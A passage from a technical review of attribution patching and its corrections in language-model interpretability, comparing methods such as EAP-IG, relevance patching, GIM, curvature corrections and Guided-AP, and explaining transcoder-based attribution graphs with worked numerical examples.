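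Attribution patching again ranked components more reliably than it estimated the sizes of their effects. On the indirect-object task, it identified 19 of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2. It missed a head that detects repeated words because the estimated effect was 4.4 times too small, which moved the head from seventh place to 27th. A head's output is a small activation, so this error shows that estimates can be poor even for small activations.

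Most of the error comes from smooth curvature in the layers after the component. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function next to the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so second-order corrections have to account for the rest of the network. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components contributed 80% of the error in GPT-2 and that a component's errors tended to recur across prompts.

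### Metrics that are flat at the start

Attribution patching fails when the metric is KL divergence, a common choice that measures how far the patched model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is at its minimum, where every derivative is zero. Syed and colleagues explain that every estimate is therefore zero too. Similarly, moving a from 2 to 0 raises the function (a − 2)² from 0 to 4, but its slope at a = 2 is zero, so an estimate from that slope is zero. ACDC can use KL divergence because it performs the patches instead of estimating their effects from derivatives.

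The log-probability of the right answer can also be nearly flat, in this case because of saturation. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the right one leads by 10 logits. If a patch puts it 2 logits behind, its log-probability falls by about 2.1, but a linear estimate from the starting slope gives a fall of only 0.0005. The logit difference falls by 12 and is easier to estimate because it leaves out the final softmax.

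The choice between these two metrics may matter less in practice than the example suggests. *AtP* mostly uses log-probability, and its rankings for the indirect-object task changed little with other metrics. However, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that estimates in fully trained models were negatively correlated with the measured effects, and notes that the method is most reliable when the gradient is reasonably large.

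### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

*AtP* looks for important components that attribution patching ranks too low. Many are queries and keys in heads with saturated attention, where the slope is close to zero even if the patch would move nearly all of the head's attention to another word.

The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly. For a query, this means computing the attention weights from the other run's query and the current run's keys, then multiplying the change in those weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. A similar calculation corrects the keys. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

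A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream, and indirectly by changing what later layers do. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can cause a large relative error in the estimated total. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If curvature makes the gradient overstate the indirect effect by 11%, at −9.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundredth of the true value.

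The second fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 10.1/11, or 0.92, which is enough to put the component back on the list. But the score isn't a better estimate of the effect, since even a perfect gradient would give 20/11, or 1.8, when the true effect is 1.

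Cancellation explains most but not all of what GradDrop recovered. For the three most badly missed neurons, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the size of the total effect. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, so if cancellation caused the miss, it must have been between different indirect routes.

The researchers compared methods by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the most important components. On Pythia-12B, even plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than patching components one by one in random order, in groups or in random subsets, and the two fixes reduced the number further. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. For neurons, GradDrop greatly raised the ranks of the important neurons that plain attribution patching had most underestimated. The main prompt pairs contrasted Barcelona and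 Spain with Beijing and China, or one set of names with another. The method was only somewhat less effective when the pair consisted of two unrelated passages of text.

These results don't contradict the large errors measured in 2026, because they concern the order of the components, not the sizes of their effects. The results also don't count false alarms, which real patches remove. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. For such averages, *AtP* recommends only the softmax fix for attention components and the plain method for neurons. It also provides a statistical test for components that the estimates missed.

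### Redundant components

In GPT-2 small, if one of the heads that copy the correct name stops working, backup heads in later layers change their attention and copy the name instead. Actually patching the head may then have almost no effect. Nanda found that attribution patching can still give a redundant head a high score, because the model's compensation is strongly nonlinear and offsets the loss only when the full change is made.

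In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied redundancy in small transformers with four layers of four heads, trained to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested on longer lists. Ye ranked the 16 heads and four feed-forward layers first by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, and then by how much accuracy fell after replacing each component's output with its average. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting. In one of the ten sorting networks it was −0.18, so the gradient ranking was slightly worse than a random one. The gradient ranking tended to place second-layer heads too high and last-layer heads too low.

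Removing the overvalued components one at a time from the sorting networks lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that prediction is the average loss for one component, and the sum of the losses would be fairer. The ten networks had 35 overvalued heads in total. If the joint test removed all of those in each network, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points per network, a quarter of the joint loss. That gap is still good evidence that the components can stand in for one another.

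The evidence that redundancy caused the bad rankings is weaker. Gradients in the sorting networks were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, which may have favoured the earlier heads whether or not they were redundant. Ye's ranking also isn't attribution patching, because it uses weight gradients and no difference between two activations. A preliminary check against activation patching, in only one network, gave a rank correlation of −0.445. The study is a good reason not to treat a large gradient as proof of importance, but it doesn't show how often attribution patching is wrong for this reason.

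### Which failures a real patch can catch

GPT-2's feed-forward units use GELU, a smooth function, so ReLU kinks don't explain attribution patching's errors on that model. Kinks can return when researchers study a model through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. These autoencoders often use ReLUs, whose kinks can add error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* leaves measuring this extra error to future work.

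Whatever causes the error in a component's estimated effect, actually patching that component corrects it. But patching a single component may still not reveal its importance if other components can replace it.

| Failure | Cause | Does patching the component alone reveal its importance? |
|---|---|---|
| A ReLU is on in one run and off in the other | Kink | Yes |
| A patch replaces the whole residual stream before normalisation | Smooth curvature without saturation | Yes |
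| An attention weight starts close to 0 or 1 | Smooth saturation | Yes |
| The metric is the log-probability of a nearly certain token | Smooth saturation | Yes |
| The metric is KL divergence from the unpatched model | Smooth curvature at a minimum | Yes |
| Direct and indirect effects nearly cancel | Interaction between components, which magnifies small errors from curvature | It gives the correct total, but not the two parts |
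| A backup head takes over | Interaction between components | Often not |
| Several components do the same job | Interaction between components | Often not, unless the patch changes them together |

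## Choosing a correction for attribution patching

Researchers have corrected attribution patching by averaging gradients along a path, changing the rules of the backward pass, adding curvature, or learning from a few real patches. Some of these corrections estimate the effect of patching one component alone, while others estimate a component's share of the effect when many change together.

The two-input example from the DeepLIFT paper shows the difference. Suppose components a and b take the place of its inputs and feed the metric

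M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching either one from 1 to 0 leaves M at 1, so each has an individual effect of 0. Patching both lowers M to 0, a joint effect of −1. To predict the result of a single patch, each component should score 0. But a circuit has to include at least one of them, and scores of 0 would discard both.

### Averaging gradients along a path

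Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied integrated gradients to the edges between components. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), runs the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings. The edge from component u to component v receives

score = (u′ − u) · (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₘ) / m

where u and u′ are the first component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Gₖ is the gradient of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to v's input, when the embeddings are x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Five steps were enough in practice, so the method takes five backward passes instead of one.

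Everything in the model changes along this path. In the example, if a and b fall steadily together, M has slope 0 for the first half of the path and slope 1 for the second. The average slope is ½, so each component's estimated effect on M is −½, and the two estimates add up to the joint effect. In a real network the scores may not add up, because an internal activation may not move in a straight line as the embeddings blend.

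Varying one component while holding the others fixed would give its individual effect instead. But that takes several backward passes per component, whereas actually patching the component gives the exact effect in one forward pass.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They ran the model on the clean prompt but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's own edges carried whatever their source components produced in that mixed run, which could differ from their clean values. The researchers then computed

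faithfulness = (circuit's metric − corrupted metric) / (clean metric − corrupted metric)

which is 1 when the circuit reproduces the model's performance. On six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat those from plain attribution patching. The gap was about 0.1 for predicting a later year, at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country, and larger for making a verb agree with its subject. On this last task, plain attribution patching gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, and after the researchers removed these heads, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges had nothing left. On the indirect-object task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patches soon passed 0.8.

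EAP-IG found better circuits without consistently estimating effects more accurately. Its advantage was mainly in identifying the top 50 or so edges. Its scores also correlated more closely with the measured effects, but their total error wasn't consistently lower, and they ranked the full set of edges less accurately.

Path averaging also works with KL divergence, because the blended inputs have nonzero gradients. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) used a version that takes less computation, averaging only the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs. They credit Hanna and colleagues with showing that it does about as well when the prompts differ in one small, specific way. For the one-kink function patched from 2 to 0, the slopes at the two ends are 0 and 1, so the estimate is −2 × ½ = −1. This is correct only because the kink is exactly halfway. If the kink were at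 0.5, the true change would be −0.5, but the estimate would still be −1.

### Replacing the backward rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it among the components of each earlier layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant. A component with activation a receives a × ρ, where ρ is a coefficient that the rules produce in place of a derivative. *RelP* puts this coefficient into the formula for attribution patching:

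score = (a_source − a_run) · ρ

Relevance patching still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Most of its rules amount to treating part of a layer as a constant during the backward pass.

| Layer | Computation | Backward rule |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Divides a vector by a measure of its size | Treat the size as constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Multiplies z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z | Treat the factor as constant |
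| Linear | Multiplies by a weight matrix | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise or favours positive contributions |
| Multiplicative gate | Multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input | Halve the gradient |
| Attention | Averages values using attention weights | Treat the weights as constant |

The experiments used the ordinary gradient for linear layers and left out the attention rule. They needed the gate rule only for the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models.

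The rule for GELU replaces the curve's slope at z with the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at z. At z = 1 the output is 0.84, so the line's slope is 0.84, while the derivative is 1.08. If a patch moves z to 0, the output falls by exactly 0.84, as the rule predicts. If it moves z to 2, the output rises by 1.11, and the derivative gives a much closer estimate than the rule. For ReLU, the line's slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the rule gives the ordinary gradient and doesn't correct for kinks.

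*RelP* compares attribution patching and relevance patching with real patches on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Each cell of the table gives the two methods' correlations with the measured effects, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
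| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The improvement is usually largest for the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs, where patches are large and plain estimates are poor. In GPT-2 Large, relevance patching raised the correlation for feed-forward outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. It was less accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, and slightly worse than the plain method for attention in GPT-2 small. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so scores that were all half the correct size would still correlate perfectly.

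A second test, on subject–verb agreement, used sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients and used much less computation.

### Allowing for redundant attention

In attention, several words can carry the same information. If one of them loses weight, the softmax shifts that weight to the others and the output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this *attention self-repair*. Let aⱼ be word j's score before the softmax, sⱼ its weight afterwards, and gⱼ the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the score is

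∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × the sum over all other words k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If the words with large weights all have the same g, the differences between their g values are zero. The remaining words have tiny weights, so the sum is close to zero.

The gradient interaction modifications (GIM) method recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. A temperature of 2 halves the scores before the softmax, which makes the weights more even. Suppose three words have scores of 6, 6 and 0, and the metric is the sum of the first two weights. The table compares the true effect of lowering scores to 0 with two estimates.

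| Change | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score only | −0.0012 | −0.0037 | −0.071 |
| First and second scores | −0.33 | −0.0074 | −0.14 |

The higher temperature brings the joint estimate much closer to the true value but makes the estimate for a single score nearly 60 times too large.

Like relevance patching, GIM treats the size in LayerNorm as constant and halves the gradient at products, but it also applies the halving inside attention. In the earlier example of a × b with a = 3 and b = 2, each factor gets a score of 3 instead of 6, so the scores correctly add up to 6. But setting a alone to zero would lower the product by 6, so a's score is only half of its individual effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other.

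They found self-repair in every input they examined, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. But their tests suggest the temperature is the least important of the three changes. For Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions, they scored individual words, then measured how much the output fell as they removed the highest-scoring ones. The result was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the temperature, 0.37 without the constant size in LayerNorm and 0.09 without the halving. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, leaving out the temperature improved this measure on five of six datasets.

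### Adding curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies* adds the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the slope changes:

estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the metric's Hessian with respect to that activation. For an activation of 768 numbers, H has 589,824 entries, but the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. To compute it, we take the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiate the result with respect to the activation. This takes one extra backward pass.

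The correction is exact for a parabola. If a is patched from 2 to 0 in (a − 2)², the gradient at 2 is 0 and the second derivative is 2, so the corrected estimate is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, which equals the true change. The correction can therefore help with KL divergence, where the plain estimate is always zero.

When the patch is large, a parabola fitted at the start can be less accurate than a straight line. If M = 1 − e^(−a) and a goes from 0 to 3, M rises by 0.95. The straight line predicts a rise of 3, and the parabola predicts a fall of 1.5. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, it estimates a rise of 0.88.

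The table uses the previous section's error measure, which covers the five heads with the largest effects. Unlike EAP-IG, the path average in the table moves each head separately.

| Model and task | Plain | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Path average, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
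| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

Five steps almost eliminated the error for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. For Pythia-410M on the same task, the error was more than twice the plain estimate's with one step and slightly smaller than the plain estimate's with five. Averaging along a path should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but Pythia's error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. Part of this error may come from something other than the approximation, such as a difference in how the estimates and the measured effects were computed.

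Five curvature steps and ten ordinary gradients both take ten backward passes, and their errors were statistically indistinguishable on seven of nine tasks. On a smooth path, computing each of the ten gradients at the midpoint of its step gives a theoretical error bound 16 times lower than using five curvature steps. In the earlier example, a patch moves the right token from 10 logits ahead to 2 behind, and its log-probability falls by 2.13. The predicted fall is 0.004 with one curvature step, 1.98 with five, and 2.12 with ten midpoint gradients.

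### What the curvature correction costs

In its main comparison, *When Attribution Patching Lies* counts two backward passes per head for one curvature step and ten for five. The correction makes little sense if it needs that many passes, because a real patch takes one forward pass per head. The paper measures the errors in the table by actually patching every head, in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

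The paper also describes a form that needs less computation, in which one Hessian-vector product covers all the components. But changing all the components at once includes their interactions in the correction. Suppose M = a × b and both a and b go from 1 to 0. Patching a alone lowers M by 1, as the gradient correctly predicts. The correction from the shared Hessian-vector product adds ½, which makes the estimate −½. Zhang and colleagues tested giving each component's change a random sign. The interactions then cancel on average, but the estimate is noisy without many repetitions.

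*When Attribution Patching Lies* offers a reliability score for deciding which estimates to correct:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |plain estimate|)

This score is the size of the correction relative to the estimate, so a high score suggests that the estimate is unreliable. In GPT-2, the head that attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of seventh scored 1.32. One curvature step moved it to 12th and raised its estimate from 0.17 to 0.40, still well below the measured effect of 0.77. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

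The paper recommends computing this score for every component and correcting only those that score above the cut-off. This saves no computation for a single-step correction, because the score's numerator already includes the correction. The score is more useful for choosing which components to test with actual activation patching.

### Where the curvature comes from

The paper blames the layers after the component because the curvature of a neuron's own activation function hardly predicts the total. A correction based on that local curvature gave errors above 750%. But the comparison has a flaw. If f is the activation function, z its input, and M′ and M″ the metric's first and second derivatives with respect to the neuron's output, then the chain rule gives

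total curvature = f″(z) × M′ + f′(z)² × M″

The first term is local and the second comes from later layers. As written, the paper's local correction uses f″(z) but omits M′, so it would fail even if the local term dominated.

The paper's other results suggest that the local term accounts for most of the error for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches just before the GELU and 4.3% for patches just after it, and only the GELU lies between them. Patching neurons after the activation function therefore removes most of the error without any correction. An attention head's output doesn't pass through an activation function of its own, so its error probably comes from later layers.

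### Why curvature can't correct for a kink

In a ReLU network whose measured output is a logit, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a one-step curvature correction adds nothing to the plain estimate. For the one-kink function patched from 2 to 0, the plain estimate and the one-step correction are both 0, while the true change is −1.

With five steps, the method takes gradients at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The slope is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the last two. Each step is −0.4, so the estimate is −0.8. The curvature terms are still zero, so all of the improvement comes from taking gradients at several points, and the method is a five-point path average that uses twice the compute. With the same compute, ten ordinary gradients, each taken in the middle of its step, give exactly −1.

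The guarantee in *When Attribution Patching Lies* doesn't cover paths that cross a kink, because it assumes that the Hessian changes at a limited rate along the path. GELU and SiLU meet this assumption. For smooth functions, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K², where K is the number of steps, so going from five steps to ten should cut the bound to a quarter. For the one-kink function, ten steps still give −0.8, because one step starts exactly on the kink, where software returns a slope of 0. Fifty steps give −0.96.

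The reliability score fails too. For a patch from 0 to 2, the plain estimate is 2, twice the true change, but the score is 0 because there is no curvature. In a ReLU network measured by a logit, every nonzero estimate would look reliable. If the metric is a log-probability, the score would reflect curvature in the final softmax but not the kinks.

### Learning the error from a few real patches

Zhang and colleagues measure some of the errors directly, so their method, Guided-AP, doesn't depend on the function being smooth. In its simplest form it works on one prompt:

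1. Compute the plain estimate for every component.
2. Sort the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and patch a few from each group.
3. Find the median error in this sample.
4. Patch the components with the largest estimates until the budget runs out.
5. Keep the measured effects, and add the median error to every other estimate.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from distorting the correction. If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5, the median is 0.1 and the mean is 1.08. Correcting by the mean would make most estimates worse.

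In Gemma-2-9B, they patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer they tested. They compared this with using the same time to patch more of the neurons with the largest estimates, without any correction. Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% on the indirect-object task, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

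The sample of neurons used to estimate the correction has to be representative. Using the median error of only the highest-ranked neurons raised the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task in Gemma. A shared correction also won't help unless the unmeasured errors tend to have the same sign.

The errors were small even before correction, and came to about 1% of the total measured effect after it. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is therefore useful when the sizes of many small effects matter, but adds little for finding the top few. On the indirect-object task, it reached an average error of 1% 7.9 times faster than patching alone. But on subject–verb agreement, 32 real patches per layer reached the same target in about a third of Guided-AP's time.

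The second form uses errors measured on earlier prompts. If a head's estimate is usually too low by the same amount, one can add that amount to its average estimate on new prompts without patching them. On factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Where it helped, the projection is that after 500 to 2,700 prompts it would save as much computation as the initial patches required.

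### Why rankings of methods conflict

GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where *When Attribution Patching Lies* measured the error for the top five heads. Yet it had the highest average score among the methods that Edin and colleagues compared across all the tasks of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. MIB tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and plots their faithfulness against their size. It then computes two scores:

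- CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better
- CMD, the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better

The table combines CPR results from two papers. The first three columns come from Edin and colleagues and the last from *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For methods that appear in both papers, the scores agree to within 0.1, except for plain attribution patching on the science questions (1.08 and 1.43).

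| Model and task | Plain | EAP-IG | GIM | Five curvature steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 | 1.94 |

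Most of these scores are well above 1, so the circuits outperform the model they come from. Suppose some edges raise a model's metric by 5 and others lower it by 2, for a total of 3. A circuit with only the helpful edges has a faithfulness of 5/3. CPR scores these circuits highly because it builds circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores. It therefore measures how well a method separates helpful edges from harmful ones, and a high value doesn't mean the circuit behaves like the model.

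CMD is closer to that question, and GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG on it. The five-step curvature correction had a lower CMD than both EAP-IG and plain attribution patching in five of the six settings. However, CMD ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores. Edin and colleagues object that this can penalise a method for correctly finding harmful edges, which enter the circuit early and lower its performance.

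It also matters whether components are patched individually or together. A circuit test corrupts thousands of edges together, which favors methods that give redundant components high scores. The error for single heads is measured by patching one head at a time, so the same high scores count as mistakes. Even exact individual effects don't guarantee the best circuit. Actually patching each edge on its own gave a CPR of 2.30 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, slightly above GIM's. For Qwen2.5-0.5B it gave only 1.21 on the same task and 0.85 on multiple choice, far below GIM's 2.02 and 2.47.

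Which components are evaluated can also reverse the ranking of methods. In a separate comparison of all the heads in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Most heads have small effects, so a method can improve the estimate for a typical head while getting the five most important ones wrong.

### Choosing by network, component and budget

The number of components is the first thing to check, because it may be small enough to run real patches on all of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so patching each head at all positions together takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, and patching whole layers takes fewer. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B, patching all the neurons in one layer would take just under a minute per prompt, and all 42 layers about 40 minutes. A correction is worth considering when there are many prompts, or when the components are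 edges or single positions.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, or a patch that crosses kinks | Path average with each point in the middle of its step | Too few points to locate the kinks |
| Attention heads in a smooth model, to find candidates | Plain attribution patching, then real patches of the top candidates | Missing heads with saturated attention |
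| Queries and keys | The exact softmax calculation from *AtP* | Redundant words can still hide an effect |
| Neurons in a smooth model | Plain attribution patching after the activation function | Neurons whose direct and indirect effects cancel |
| Residual stream or whole feed-forward layers, at many positions | Relevance patching | Weaker results in the largest model tested |
| A circuit of edges | EAP-IG with five steps, or GIM if one backward pass is the limit | Scores that don't predict single patches |
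| Accurate sizes for thousands of neurons on one prompt | Guided-AP | A sample that doesn't represent the rest |
| Average effects over thousands of prompts of one kind | Guided-AP with errors learned from earlier prompts | Corrections that make the averages worse |
| KL divergence as the metric | EAP-IG | Too few steps |

The curvature correction isn't the first choice in any row of the table. For individual effects, real patches take less compute than its exact form, and its shared form mixes interactions into the estimates. The correction does well on MIB, but those results use the exact form, computed separately for each edge.

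Most of the evidence comes from a few short tasks with one-word answers, so a small trial on the model in question is a better guide than a published ranking. One can patch 50 randomly chosen components and the 50 with the largest estimates, then compare the corrections' errors on both groups. If the aim is to find a circuit, the trial should instead build circuits of the same size from each method's scores and compare their faithfulness.

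## Reading a circuit from a linearised copy of the model

Attribution patching and its corrections estimate effects in the original model, where nonlinear layers can make a linear estimate wrong. Another approach builds a copy of the model that is almost linear for one prompt and reads each contribution from the copy. These contributions are exact for the copy, but the original model may respond differently to a change.

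A language model has no linear regions like those of a ReLU network, so researchers have to replace or freeze its nonlinear parts.

### Transcoders and linear computation graphs

A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, with only a few of its units active at a time. These units are called features. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and two larger models. Each feature computes

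activation = ReLU(e · x + b)

where x is the layer's input, e is the feature's encoder vector and b is a bias. Each feature also has a decoder vector d. The transcoder multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant. A penalty on activations during training keeps most of them at zero.

If feature s comes before feature t, its direct contribution to t's input at the same word is

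contribution = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Only the activation a_s depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed after training, whereas an ordinary gradient through a feed-forward layer changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used these fixed weights to find the word pieces that would most activate one GPT-2 feature. These word pieces were endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", which suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames.

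Features at different words interact through attention heads. Once a head's attention weights are fixed, it also applies a linear function. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this linearity to turn GPT-2 small into a graph, with transcoders for the feed-forward layers and sparse autoencoders for the embeddings and attention outputs. Each node applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of earlier nodes, so direct effects between nodes are linear, but effects that pass through other nodes may not be.

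Ge and colleagues proved that the contributions of the graph's starting nodes sum to the value of its output node, just as gradient-times-input scores sum to the output of a ReLU network without biases. They could therefore score a circuit without intervening on the model, which avoids interference from backup heads. But the score can't reveal those backups, because the calculation never reruns the model with a component missing.

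### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model. They built what they call an attribution graph in four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest had 30 million features for Haiku and 10 million for the research model.
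2. Run the original model on the prompt, then freeze its attention patterns and the denominators by which its normalisation layers divide.
3. At each layer and word, add an error term equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's version.
4. For each active feature and likely output word, run a backward pass that treats the feed-forward outputs, attention patterns and denominators as constants. This gives the weight w of every connection into that node.

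The edge from feature s to feature t is a_s × w. The edges into t, including those from word embeddings and error terms, sum exactly to t's pre-activation. The features use JumpReLU, which returns the pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. These thresholds are the only nonlinearities left in the copy.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node to add up to 1, multiply the edges along each path to the answer and add the results. If feature A supplies half of B's input, B supplies 40% of the answer's input, and A supplies another 10% directly, then A's influence is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. This pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the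 explained share of behaviour by 20%.

### What is exact

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the copy has the same activations and outputs as the original model only on the prompt that supplied its error terms. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error terms would supply every feed-forward output.

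Ameisen and colleagues also ran the research model with the transcoder but without error terms or frozen values. This version chose the same next word as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. They had picked only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so they can hide the start of a computation. When Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

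### One feature with a threshold of 1

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and two inputs that contribute 0.7 and 0.6. Its pre-activation is 1.3, which is above the threshold, so the feature outputs 1.3.

| Change | New pre-activation | Change in activation according to the edges | Actual change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first input by 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Remove the first input | 0.6 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
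| Remove the second input | 0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Remove both | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The edges give the correct pre-activation in every row, but they don't predict the activation correctly when removing one input switches the feature off. Removing either input alone then lowers the activation by the full 1.3, so the two individual effects add up to twice the joint effect.

An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1 would switch at the same point, but removing the first input would only lower its activation from 0.3 to zero. The edge would therefore overstate the effect instead of understating it. The results differ because a JumpReLU's output jumps at its threshold.

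A simple check is to compare each edge with the feature's margin, the distance between its pre-activation and its threshold. Here the margin is 0.3 and both edges are larger, so removing either input switches the feature off.

The graph also omits features that are off but that an intervention would switch on. If a third input of −0.5 holds the pre-activation at 0.8, the feature is off and doesn't appear in the graph. Removing that input raises the pre-activation to 1.3 and switches the feature on. Haiku's "can't answer" features are a real example, because other features suppress them when the model recognises a name. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

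Changes in attention or in the normalisation denominators are missing too, because the copy keeps both at their original values.

### How well the graphs predicted interventions

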